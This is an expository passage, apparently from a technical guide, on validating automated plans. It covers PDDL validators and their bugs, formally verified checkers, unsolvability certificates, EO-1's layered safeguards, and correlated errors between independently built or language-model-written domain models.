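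Two instantaneous actions, or the end points of two actions with durations, may happen at the same moment only if they do not interfere. Under the rule in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022), neither action may change a fact that the other's precondition mentions or add a fact that the other removes. So `pause-writes` cannot happen at the moment `copy` starts, because `copy` requires writes to be off and `pause-writes` turns them off.

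VAL uses a tolerance to determine whether two events are simultaneous. The default is 0.01 in the plan's time unit, according to the documentation hosted by King's College London. If the unit is hours, 0.01 is 36 seconds, so VAL would treat a copy that starts 20 seconds after the pause as simultaneous with it and reject a good plan. For timed plans, the tolerance should therefore be well below the shortest gap that matters.

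### Quantities that change continuously

Some conditions concern quantities that change while an action runs, such as the charge in a battery. In PDDL, a modeller can give the rate at which a quantity changes, and that rate may depend on other quantities:

dfᵢ/dt = gᵢ(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

A moving car's speed is the rate of change of its distance, and its acceleration is the rate of change of its speed. If the car starts at speed v₀ and has constant acceleration a, its speed after t seconds is v₀ + at and the distance covered is v₀t + ½at². VAL has to solve such equations before it can test any condition on the distance.

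In general this would be impractical, so Howey and colleagues identify a restriction that keeps every quantity a polynomial in t. The rates may use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but may not divide by a changing quantity. No quantity's rate may depend on that quantity, directly or through others. The proof is by induction, starting with quantities that have constant rates, which are linear in t. Quantities whose rates are built from these are also polynomials, because the integral of a polynomial is a polynomial, and the same argument applies at each later step. If a quantity's rate does depend on the quantity itself, as when a tank drains more slowly as it empties, the solution can be an exponential function. Division by a changing quantity can lead to logarithms.

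The restriction was too tight for Howey and colleagues' own application, planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. The lander's battery charged from sunlight while its instruments drew power, and the charge had to stay at or above a minimum. They therefore extended VAL to certain exponential functions and began to test numerical methods for harder equations.

When a quantity is changing, VAL must check an invariant over a whole interval. If a linear expression satisfies the condition at both ends, it also does so everywhere in between. A nonlinear expression can satisfy the condition at both ends but break it in the middle, so VAL finds the roots, where the expression crosses or touches zero, and uses them to divide the interval.

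Howey and colleagues give this example of an invariant, which must hold for every t in the open interval (0, 10):

(t² − 9t + 14 ≥ 0) or (t > 1 and t ≤ 8)

The quadratic equals (t − 2)(t − 7), so its roots are 2 and 7. It is positive outside the roots and negative between them. Within the interval, the quadratic condition therefore holds on (0, 2] and on [7, 10), while the other condition holds on (1, 8]. Together they give

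(0, 2] ∪ (1, 8] ∪ [7, 10) = (0, 10)

The invariant holds throughout, although neither part does so alone. At t = 5 the quadratic is −6, and at t = 9 the condition t ≤ 8 fails. If the second condition had been t > 3 and t ≤ 8, neither part would have held from just after t = 2 up to and including t = 3, and the plan would have been invalid.

A validator must find every root. The quadratic is 14 at one end of the interval and 24 at the other, so a program that missed both roots would wrongly treat it as positive throughout, and would pass an invariant consisting of the quadratic condition alone. VAL can also optionally assume that an invariant holds if it is too complex to verify. A plan reported as "valid" with that option is valid only if the assumed conditions hold, and someone still has to check them by hand.

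Later versions of VAL can also check plans against changes the agent doesn't cause. A problem file can include timed changes, such as a shop opening at 8 and closing at 17, and VAL inserts these into the plan as special actions. A domain file can define events, such as a flood when a bath with a running tap reaches its brim. The company could have included its nightly billing job in the model this way if it had thought of it.

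### What a useful verdict contains

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. This is enough for a competition judge, but someone correcting the plan also needs to know which action failed first, which of its conditions was unmet, and what would repair it. VAL's verbose mode reports all three.

Howey and colleagues derive the repair advice from the structure of the condition. The advice is to make a required fact true if it is false, and a forbidden fact false if it is true. If the condition has several parts joined by "and", the advice covers every unmet part, but if they are joined by "or", satisfying any one of them is enough.

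In the documentation's example, a character called Bob is about to read a book. The action requires either that he has the book and it is open, or that the book is not worth reading. Bob has the book, which is worth reading but closed. VAL's advice is to make the book either open or not worth reading. This is logically correct, but VAL has no information about which facts anybody could or should change.

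Here is how the advice would work for the faulty database plan `start-new`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old`:

- The first check fails at step 2, `copy`. The unmet condition is that writes be off, and the advice is to make `writes-on` false. Only `pause-writes` does this, so the planner inserts it before `copy`.
- In the second check, every action is applicable, but the final state misses the goal because `writes-on` is false. The advice is to make it true. Only `resume-writes` does this, so the planner adds it at the end.
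- The third check accepts `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old`, `resume-writes`.

The repair was easy because only one action could produce each missing condition. Howey and colleagues make such repairs automatically and let a person choose when there are several options. In the worst case, following the advice is as hard as planning from scratch, because an inserted action can have unmet preconditions and can undo what later steps need.

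By default, a validator also stops at the first failure. VAL has an option to continue, which can reveal several faults in one run. But VAL then computes the later results as if the failed action had taken effect, so they are less reliable.

### Bugs in validators

Even with a correct domain model, a validator can give a wrong verdict because of a bug in its code. Abdulaziz and Lammich tested two validators, VAL and INVAL, and found faults in both. Patrik Haslum wrote INVAL in Common Lisp to stay close to the definition of PDDL.

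The most dangerous one made VAL accept invalid plans. In some cases VAL did not distinguish the fact `(P OA OB)` from `(P O AOB)`, probably because both become `POAOB` without spaces. A similar collision could occur in a larger version of the database domain. Suppose `(copied app dbeu)` means that the database `app` is on the server `dbeu`, and `(copied appdb eu)` means that the database `appdb` is on the server `eu`. If VAL confused the two facts, it could accept a plan that deletes the only copy of `app` when the company had copied only `appdb`.

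Another fault made VAL reject some valid plans that contained an action that, like `start-new`, has no preconditions. VAL also crashed on 111 problem instances from past planning competitions. INVAL never finished on domains with circular types unless the user turned off its type checker. Types are circular if, for example, a domain file declares that every server is a machine and every machine is a server.

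Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all these bugs to the developers. Anyone who depends on VAL can easily test their own copy with the two confusable facts. Researchers had used the competition problems for years without the false accepts showing up, so a validator can pass a large set of standard tests and still have a serious fault. A system that runs a plan unless VAL rejects it will run every plan on which VAL crashes, so it should require an explicit "valid" first.

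Such faults could have wider effects where developers use a validator to train language models. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, counts any plan that passes VAL as correct in its plan-generation tasks, without using a reference answer. A bug that lets invalid plans through would therefore cause wrong answers to count as correct.

### Validators with a proof of correctness

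VAL's code is hard to compare with the definition of a valid plan, partly because it is written in C++ and optimised for speed. By Abdulaziz and Lammich's rough count, the definition takes up 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL. They wrote it in 50 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical definitions and proofs, in which a small kernel checks every proof step.

They then wrote a faster validator and proved that it agrees with the 50-line definition. In simplified form, the theorem states:

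check(P, π) succeeds if and only if P is well formed and π is valid for P

The theorem's "only if" direction rules out false accepts, such as those caused by the confused facts, and its "if" direction rules out false rejects, such as those for actions without preconditions. Both guarantees are relative to the model in P, so the validator can still accept a bad plan or reject a good one if that model is wrong about the domain.

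The proof proceeds by refinement. It starts with a definition in terms of sets, replaces the definition with an algorithm, then replaces the sets with efficient data structures, and shows at each step that the answers stay the same. Isabelle then generates a program in the language Standard ML. On the 70 plans from the VisitAll domain, the slowest check took 0.5 seconds with VAL, 1.3 seconds with the verified validator and 51 seconds with INVAL.

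Abdulaziz and Lammich note that the proof does not cover the parser, which turns the PDDL files into the validator's internal form, or the command line, which passes on the files and displays the result. If the parser dropped the "not" from the precondition of `copy`, the validator would correctly check the plan against the wrong problem. People must also trust Isabelle's kernel, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware. Someone also has to read the 50 lines and agree that they define "valid" correctly. To support that judgement, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several sanity checks, for example that a well-formed plan never leads to a state with undeclared facts or objects of the wrong type.

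The verified validator also handles only part of PDDL. Its supported features cover most competition problems but do not include conditional effects. The more careful version of `resume-writes`, which makes the copy out of date if the old server is still answering users, would therefore have to be split into two actions, one for before the switch and one for after it.

Abdulaziz and Koller extended the approach to durative actions, but not to continuous change. Their validator computes with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance and does not reject a plan just because two actions are close together. On plans for the domains of the 2014 competition, its verdicts always matched VAL's. It was slower than VAL, but never took more than a second. Its parser, again, has not been proved correct.

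*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses another theorem prover, Lean. Its method converts a PDDL problem into Lean and checks the plan there. A soundness theorem guarantees that if the Lean check succeeds, the corresponding PDDL plan solves the original problem, provided that the conversion produced a matching problem.

### Checking a claim that no plan exists

A planner may report that no plan exists. A validator cannot test this claim, because it has no plan to run. The planner has to supply other evidence, called a certificate, that a separate program can check.

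The database example with an overly strict rule has a very small certificate. In that model, the new server can start only when the old one is no longer answering users. Consider these two states:

- `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on`
- `old-exists`, `old-serving`

The first state is the initial state. Its only applicable action is `pause-writes`, which leads to the second state. The only applicable action there is `resume-writes`, which leads back to the first. Neither state satisfies the goal, so no sequence of actions can reach it. A checker needs to confirm only that the set of these two states contains the initial state, that no action leads out of the set, and that it contains no goal state. The certificate correctly proves that the goal is unreachable in the model, but the model is wrong.

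Real problems rarely have such small sets. A plan is its own certificate and is usually short. But *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025, revised 2026) explains that a certificate showing no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect.

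Wang and Abdulaziz built a system for problems with durative actions. It works in four stages:

1. A program replaces the general actions with concrete ones.
2. An encoder translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks.
3. An existing tool, TChecker, searches for a way to reach the goal in this network. If it finds none, it produces a certificate.
4. A separate checker tests the certificate.

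An Isabelle/HOL proof shows that if the problem has a plan, the network can reach its goal. So if the network cannot reach the goal, there is no plan. The certificate checker has also been formally proved correct. TChecker has no such proof and does not need one, because the checker would reject a bad certificate. The first-stage program is unproved and has to be trusted, along with the parser, Isabelle's kernel, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware.

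The system proved that 75 of 397 benchmark problems have no plan. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes, and gave no verdict on the other 11. The unverified tool nuXmv settled 146 of the same problems, so the system currently offers a stronger guarantee but settles fewer problems. The theorem also requires that an action never overlap with another run of itself, that invariants contain no "or", and that numeric quantities be integers.

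The proofs run to about 43,000 lines. Wang and Abdulaziz report that Anthropic's Claude models generated more than 99% of the roughly 15,800 lines that deal with numeric quantities. Isabelle's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so it would reject an invalid step. It cannot check whether the definitions and the theorem express what people meant, so a person still has to read those.

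## Where an independent model comes from and how independent it is

Even a validator with a proof of correctness assumes its domain file is correct. Anyone who sets up a check therefore has to find a second model and work out what it has in common with the planner's model.

### Five sources of a second model

The company with the database could get a second model from its engineers, its written procedures, a simulator, its logs or a language model.

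| Source | Cost | Typical gaps | What it may share with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing by hand | Much expert time | Things too obvious to mention, or that nobody has met yet | Authors and manuals |
| Operating rules and specifications | Low if they exist, though somebody has to formalise them | Effects of actions | The documents behind the planner's model |
| Simulator | High to build, low to run | Parts that its developers simplified or held constant | Assumptions about the equipment, sometimes code |
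| Logs | Low if the company already keeps them | Actions that nobody tried | The data, if the planner also learned from them |
| Language model | Very low | Unstated conditions and local facts | Training data, or the whole language model |

Engineers writing an independent model can include knowledge that nobody has written down, such as that one old server takes an hour to restart. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, gives an idea of how much work writing a model takes. It describes a software agent that planned observations on board a NASA satellite, Earth Observing-1. The agent's planning and execution programs were already mature, so most of the development effort went into two models of the spacecraft. If the same engineers write both the independent model and the planner's model, they will probably leave the same things out of both.

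Operating rules take less work to obtain because somebody has already collected them. The satellite's procedures, for example, limited one instrument to 19 minutes of continuous use and another to 60, because of heat. A checker can use such limits to reject a plan, but not to establish that the plan reaches its goal, because they do not describe what each action achieves. If the company's procedures forbid deleting a database within a week of a switch, a checker can enforce the delay but cannot tell from the rule whether the new server has the data.

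A simulator computes effects, so one can run a whole plan in it. The company might rehearse the migration on two spare servers with test data and simulated users. The rehearsal would show what happens when users change the data during a copy, but it would miss the nightly billing job because the company doesn't bill test customers.

Logs can contain facts that nobody thought of, such as the billing job in the old server's connection log. But they record only what people did, not which steps were required and which were habits. If the engineers always paused writes before copying and always worked at night, a program that learns from the logs might conclude that `copy` requires paused writes and must run at night. If the planner produced the logs, they omit whatever the planner never tries.

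A language model can write a domain file in minutes from a manual or a description, but in the Logistics experiments language models often omitted conditions that people leave unstated. A model also cannot include the billing job unless somebody gives it a document or log that mentions the job. If the planner is a language model too, both may have learned the same misconceptions from the same text.

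Combining these sources can help because they have different gaps. The tool's manual probably describes the pause before copying, which can't be inferred from the logs, but it omits the billing job, which is in the logs.

### What two models can have in common

Two models from different departments may still rely on the same mistaken sentence in a manual. "Independent" is too vague to audit as a whole, but an auditor can check its parts one at a time.

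| Part | How to check it | Errors that a difference can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Compare names, and ask whether the authors discussed the domain | One person's slips and misreadings |
| Source documents | Compare the lists of documents that each author used | Mistakes and omissions in one document |
| Notation | Ask whether anyone converted one file from the other | Typing and translation errors |
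| Training data | Compare language models, their providers and any published data sources | Misconceptions learned from one body of text |
| Code | Compare parsers, libraries and file generators | Bugs in one program |

Two models in different notations can look independent and still share the gaps in their source. Suppose the manual for the copying tool fails to mention that writes must stop. Working from that manual, one engineer writes the `copy` action in PDDL and a colleague writes it as a Python function. If the first engineer types `old-serving` instead of `old-exists`, a comparison will probably expose the slip, because the colleague is unlikely to make the same one. But neither version requires a pause, so both accept the plan that copies data while users are changing it.

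If a program had converted the PDDL file to Python, even the typing error would be in both files. Comparing them could then expose only bugs in the converter and later changes to one file. A different person has to read the manual to catch a misreading of it, and somebody has to use another document or try the tool to catch an error in the manual itself. Each of these checks takes more work than the one before, and only trying the tool provides information that doesn't depend on what anybody wrote about it.

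A language model's training data is the hardest part to audit because providers rarely publish all of it. An auditor may instead have to measure how often two models make the same mistakes.

### Redundant safeguards on Earth Observing-1

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000. From January 2004, an onboard software agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, planned and carried out observations. If it detected fresh lava in an image of a volcano, for example, it could schedule another image. The mission had cost over $100 million, and ground staff were in contact with the satellite for only a few short periods a day, so the agent's plans had to be safe without human supervision.

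The software had three layers. CASPER, the planner, scheduled activities such as taking an image or sending data to the ground. SCL, short for Spacecraft Command Language, expanded each activity into detailed commands and checked conditions before issuing them. The satellite's original flight software carried out the commands. Its fault-protection function could reject dangerous commands from any source and put the satellite into a safe state.

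Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain that the team put safety constraints into every layer where this was feasible. Take the danger of exposing the instruments to the sun:

- CASPER had to plan manoeuvres for times when the instrument covers were closed.
- SCL refused to run a manoeuvre if the covers were open.
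- The flight software put the satellite into its safe state if the covers were open and it was pointing near the sun.
- Operators on the ground checked the satellite's orientation whenever the covers were open.

Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe the aim as having "redundant means" to enforce all known operating constraints. A constraint that nobody knew about could still be missing everywhere, and the layers were not all independent of one another. Some of the safeguards flew on the satellite, while others belonged to the test equipment:

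| Safeguard | Where it ran | How the engineers produced it | What it shared with CASPER's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL's model | On board | The team that built CASPER's model wrote it in the same process | Authors and source documents |
| Some of SCL's checks | On board | A program generated them from CASPER's model | Everything except the notation |
| Fault protection | On board | It belonged to the satellite's flight software, which had its own test plan | Some content, since the team consulted its documents when writing CASPER's model |
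| Software simulator | Workstations and simple testbeds | It checked activities against the constraints in CASPER's model | The constraints |
| Safety monitor | Ground tests | Its developers worked without knowledge of either model | The list of constraints from the safety and model reviews |
| VSat, a simulator of the satellite | More realistic testbeds | Its developers worked independently of the agent's software | No code, but possibly assumptions about the satellite |

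The generated checks restate the rules in a second notation, but no one interprets the requirements a second time. Cichy and colleagues print a CASPER rule for calibrating the Hyperion instrument, along with the SCL check generated from it. According to their text and the comments in the code, the instrument's cover must be open, but both the rule and the check require it to be "closed". This may be a misprint in the article. If the real rule had contained the mistake, however, the generated check would have contained it too and would not have caught it.

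Generated checks are still useful, because the state of the satellite can change after CASPER has made a plan. In another example, just before SCL starts a recording, it checks that the recorder has room under its limit of 63 files. This check catches an unexpected lack of room, but would not catch a wrong limit in CASPER's model.

The safety monitor was much more independent. It read only the commands the agent issued and tracked each constraint separately, so it could catch an error in either model or in the software that used them. But its constraints came from the same reviews as CASPER's and SCL's, so it could not catch a hazard that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers did bring in outside knowledge, as they included engineers and operators with three years' experience of the satellite. Specialists in each of its subsystems also drew up a list of hazards.

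### What went wrong in flight, and what caught it

By July 2005 the agent had had about 25 anomalies, according to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. Four of them cost images. The commonest type was an incorrect model of the satellite in CASPER and SCL. The report describes 14 anomalies in detail, and classifies five as modelling errors:

| Date | What was wrong | How it came to light |
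|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | SCL required a correct voltage and current before switching on the transceiver, but these readings were valid only once it was on | Operators saw warnings and started the data transfer by hand |
| August 2004 | CASPER scheduled the recorder to stop just before the instruments did | Analysis of the commands afterwards; SCL had a rule against this but let the command through |
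| January 2005 | CASPER's model allowed no command to switch on a transceiver that was already on, so when operators switched it on by hand, CASPER dropped the next ground contact | The contact did not start |
| February 2005 | CASPER mishandled two overlapping observations, then kept deleting later ones | Operators noticed that no images were arriving, after the loss of 11 |
| June 2005 | CASPER opened the instrument covers without a command to close them | SCL found the covers open before a manoeuvre and closed them |

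Of these five errors, SCL's checks caught one on board and missed another, and in July 2004 the error was in SCL itself. People on the ground dealt with most of the rest. In June 2005, SCL kept the satellite from turning with its covers open, which is the clearest success for redundancy. NASA JPL does not specify whether this check was handwritten or generated. Either would have worked, because the fault was closer to a reasoning error than to a missing rule. CASPER's model already contained the rule about covers, and the fix was a patch to the scheduling algorithm.

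In August 2004, SCL applied a correct rule to outdated data. The two commands came so close together that SCL's database had not yet updated whether the instruments were running, so the rule gave the wrong answer. Adding more rules about the recorder would not have helped. The team changed CASPER's model to leave more time between the commands.

In December 2004, mission planners gave two observations the same file number on the recorder. CASPER could not catch the error because the team had left the software needed to express this constraint out of the onboard version, to save memory and reduce risk. At a lower layer, the recorder's own software and SCL both reported errors when the second observation was due, which was too late to save the recording but did identify the fault. The team then added a check for duplicate numbers to the script that prepared requests on the ground.

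Tests on the ground missed many modelling errors, even though Cichy and colleagues ran more than six simulated years of operations in the first six months of testing. No testbed had a real transceiver, and the simulation held the transceiver's voltage and current at the values for "on", so SCL's impossible condition was always satisfied in tests. VSat, the independently developed simulator, got the timing of some commands wrong. On the satellite, the instruments received these commands several seconds later than in the tests, a serious error for an eight-second observation. Developing VSat separately had not given its developers a measurement of this delay.

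The team also removed several checks for time-critical commands because data about the satellite's state reached SCL at varying rates. NASA JPL notes that, for those commands, SCL worked much like the original command sequences and could no longer confirm that the commands were safe. Anyone judging a layered design needs a list of the checks that actually run, since the design documents may include more.

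These records cannot show how much the redundancy improved safety. There was no flight with only one layer to compare against, and an error shared by every layer would have been counted only if it had visible consequences.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had already tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, argued in 1984 that combining versions could raise reliability while reducing the need to test each one.

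Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test cases. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the original conclusion, as quoted by the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, Knight and Leveson reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level and limit this result to the particular problem in their experiment.

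Advocates of N-version programming objected that the programmers had not followed the method's strict development process, and that a better process would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that their critics had misstated what they did and what they concluded, since they had tested only the hypothesis that failures are independent. They also quoted Avizienis, who had described the method's fundamental "conjecture" as the idea that separate programming efforts would prevent versions from sharing faults.

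A second version can still help despite this result. Hatton later argued that several independently written versions are likely to be more reliable together than a single version. Other researchers replied that his argument depends on the benefit of voting continuing to grow as the versions improve, and presented data suggesting that it may not. The safest lesson for plan checking is that separate authors do not guarantee independent errors, so multiplying two error rates does not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

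### How much a correlation costs

Suppose the planner's model and the independent model are each wrong about 5% of the actions in a domain, so p = 0.05. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong about the same action with probability

p² = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

To allow for dependence, write 1 for each action that a model gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right. The two models give two columns of ones and zeros. Let ρ be the correlation between the columns, which is their covariance divided by their common variance. The covariance is Pr(both wrong) − p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Therefore

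Pr(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both models are wrong about an action is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%, about ten times the figure for independent errors. When the planner's model is wrong about an action, the chance that the independent model is wrong too is 52.5%, compared with 5% for independent errors. The independent model would therefore be right on just under half of the actions that the planner's model gets wrong, although it is right on 95% of all actions.

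For a plan with six different actions, the correlation between the two models' errors raises the chance that both are wrong about at least one action from 1.5% to about 15%, if errors in different actions are unrelated. The company can reduce this risk by making the models more accurate or less alike. At these values, the two changes have about the same effect. Halving both models' error rates reduces the risk for a single action from 2.6% to 1.3%, and halving the correlation reduces it to 1.4%.

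Two modellers who have never met and share no documents or code can still make errors with a correlation of 0.5, merely because some actions are harder to model than others. Suppose that 10% of the actions are subtle, that each modeller gets half of these wrong, independently of the other, and that both get all the easy ones right. Each model is then wrong about 5% of all actions. Both are wrong about 10% × ½ × ½ = 2.5% of them, which gives a correlation of 0.47. The same mechanism could produce joint failures among programs written in isolation.

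These figures are upper limits on what the check misses, because an error escapes only if both models are wrong in a compatible way. Suppose the planner's version of `copy` lacks the condition that writes be off. If the independent model has only the same error, a plan that copies without pausing writes passes. If the independent model includes that condition but wrongly requires `old-serving` to be false, the plan still fails. If it lacks the condition on writes and has the wrong requirement on `old-serving`, the plan fails for a bad reason, but an engineer who investigates may discover the missing condition.

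If c is the probability that two errors about the same action are compatible, the share of actions with an unseen error is

c × (p² + ρp(1 − p))

With c = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, it is 1.6%. With c = 0.6 and independent errors, it is 0.15%.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again, because language models have made each version cheap. A company could likewise use one language model to plan and another to write the independent domain model. The protection this gives depends on how often the two language models make the same mistakes.

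Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of language models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Language models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
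|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face after controlling for accuracy and the other recorded features. Switching to another provider therefore removes only a small part of the agreement. Some pairs with no publicly known connection made nearly identical errors. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

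Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them. When the researchers had one language model judge another's answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A language model that checks plans from memory could likewise approve a bad plan if it would have made the same mistake.

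*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote discards a correct minority, but a plan check can stop at any disagreement and call in a person. That person would have had a correct answer among the 15 on nearly every question, but would have had to look into many disagreements.

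*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a smaller comparison, which it labels exploratory, of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across runs, so asking each model several times would not have flagged most of these errors as doubtful.

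None of these percentages is the ρ in the formula above. The 60% on HELM is closer to c, since it is the chance that two errors match once both models are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In the example with 5% error rates and c = 0.6, this measure is 1.5% if errors are independent. If ρ = 0.5, it is 21%, so the models would agree on about a fifth of the actions that at least one of them gets wrong.

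A domain model can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two faulty domain models may match less often than two wrong answers do. But both could easily leave out the same condition, and two models that omit the pause will agree exactly. A company that uses language models for both jobs can't tell from public leaderboards how often this will happen, but it can give them different material. If the second language model writes its rules from the copying tool's manual and the server's connection log, and the planner has seen neither, the language models' shared training matters less for everything those documents cover.

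## Testing the independent model before relying on it

When the independent model rejects a plan that the planner's model accepts, either model may be wrong. A company that always trusted the independent model would reject good plans wherever that model is too strict, and might copy its mistakes into the planner's model. The company therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, and it should test the independent model before any plan depends on it.

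### Settling a disagreement

Four steps will settle most disagreements:

1. Isolate the disputed action.
2. Consult the document that the rule came from.
3. Observe the action in a safe copy of the system.
4. Correct whichever model was wrong, then rerun its tests.

To find the disputed action, one runs the plan under both models in parallel and stops at the first action that only one model allows, or after which the two predict different states. The validator's error message is not enough to identify it, because an action can fail when its own precondition is wrong or when an earlier action lacks an effect, as Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*. In the migration plan that resumes writes before the switch, the more careful model rejects `switch` at step 5, but the disputed action is `resume-writes`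 at step 4, after which only one model makes `copied` false.

If one modeller misread the source document or mistyped a rule, checking the document is enough to settle the matter. If the document doesn't answer the question or might be wrong, somebody has to try the action. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) describes filling in the action with concrete objects and confirming that, whenever its preconditions hold in the application, the action is possible and produces the listed effects.

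The company could test whether `copy` needs paused writes by running it between two spare servers while a script keeps changing the data, then comparing the two databases. One matching result would be weak evidence because the changes might have missed the vulnerable moment, so the engineers should repeat the trial under heavy use.

The trial may show that one or both models need correcting. *An Integrated Development Environment for Planning Domain Modeling* (2018) describes KAVI, a tool that finds the flawed action in a plan and advises the user on changing the domain model instead of the plan. This is useful when the independent model is at fault. But if staff loosen that model every time it rejects a plan, it will gradually turn into a copy of the planner's model, so they should record the evidence for each change.

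### Files and test plans

Testing starts by running the files through a parser, which finds missing brackets, undeclared facts and arguments of the wrong type. Another simple check finds contradictions, such as an action that makes the same fact both true and false. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) warns that a problem file can pass and still contain the wrong initial state or goal.

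The next step is to test the model on plans known to work, such as those in the company's records of earlier migrations. If the model rejects one, the model has an unnecessary precondition or lacks an effect, or the record is incomplete. These plans cannot reveal a missing precondition.

To test the model, the company needs plans that are known to fail. Some will be in its incident reports, and engineers can make others by removing or swapping steps in a good plan. Each should fail at the right step and for the right reason. For example, `start-new`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old` should fail at step 2, and only because writes are on.

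A model can pass every test plan and still contain many errors. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used 12 planning-competition domains into which researchers had introduced errors by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that had to work and plans that had to fail at a stated step. An existing repair program searched for the smallest set of changes that would make the domain pass all these tests. By design, the repaired domains always passed, but on average only 69% of the program's changes were correct, and it found only 41% of the corrections needed. Several sets of changes can satisfy the same tests, and the program has no information about what the actions are supposed to mean.

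### States that should be impossible

Test plans cover only the sequences somebody thought of. Another approach is to write down a rule that should hold in every state, called an invariant, and look for a way to break it. For the migration, one invariant is that the data always exists somewhere, so `old-exists` or `copied` must be true.

One can test the rule by checking whether any action could lead from a state that obeys it to one that breaks it. `delete-old` would do so from a state where `new-serving` and `old-exists` are true and `copied` is false. That state can never arise, because `switch` requires `copied`, and adding a second rule, that `copied` is true whenever `new-serving` is, excludes it from the test. Both rules hold initially, and no action can break either one while both hold, so they hold in every reachable state. McCluskey and colleagues report that GIPO, a tool for building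 domain models, included a check of this kind.

The alternative is a model checker, a program that explores every state the actions can reach and returns a counterexample if any state breaks the rule. In the database model, only 10 of the 64 states are reachable from the initial state, so a person could check them by hand, but a model with 30 facts has more than a billion possible states.

According to *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010), tests can show only that errors exist, whereas model checking can also show that there are none, though usually only for domains of moderate size. "None" here means no violations of the stated rules. Cesta and colleagues worked on a planner for the European spacecraft Mars Express. One of their example rules requires the spacecraft to communicate with Earth at some point after every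 scientific observation. Model checkers can also handle rules like this one, which concern a whole sequence of states.

### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Suppose the modeller forgets that `delete-old` requires `new-serving`. A model checker will immediately find that running `delete-old` first destroys the only copy of the data. But no sound planner would start with `delete-old`, because `copy` needs the old database and the goal would be unreachable without it.

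In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that researchers had overlooked this difference. One of their examples comes from earlier work on a system with two activities that consume data, several that produce it, and a buffer with room for four blocks. The planner's goal was to schedule five data-producing activities. A model checker reported a sequence that ran both consuming activities while the buffer was empty and then filled it with four blocks, leaving no room for a fifth. Shrinah and Eder object that a sound planner would never return this sequence, because it misses the goal. A designer who tries to rule out such sequences may restrict the model unnecessarily and block good plans.

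Their remedy is to make the model checker look only for sequences that break the rule and also reach the goal. Let p be the safety rule and g the goal, and let F mean "at some point". The model checker then tests the property

p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

A counterexample to p′ is a sequence in which p fails at some point and g holds at some point. Shrinah and Eder also block every action once the goal is reached, since a planner would stop there.

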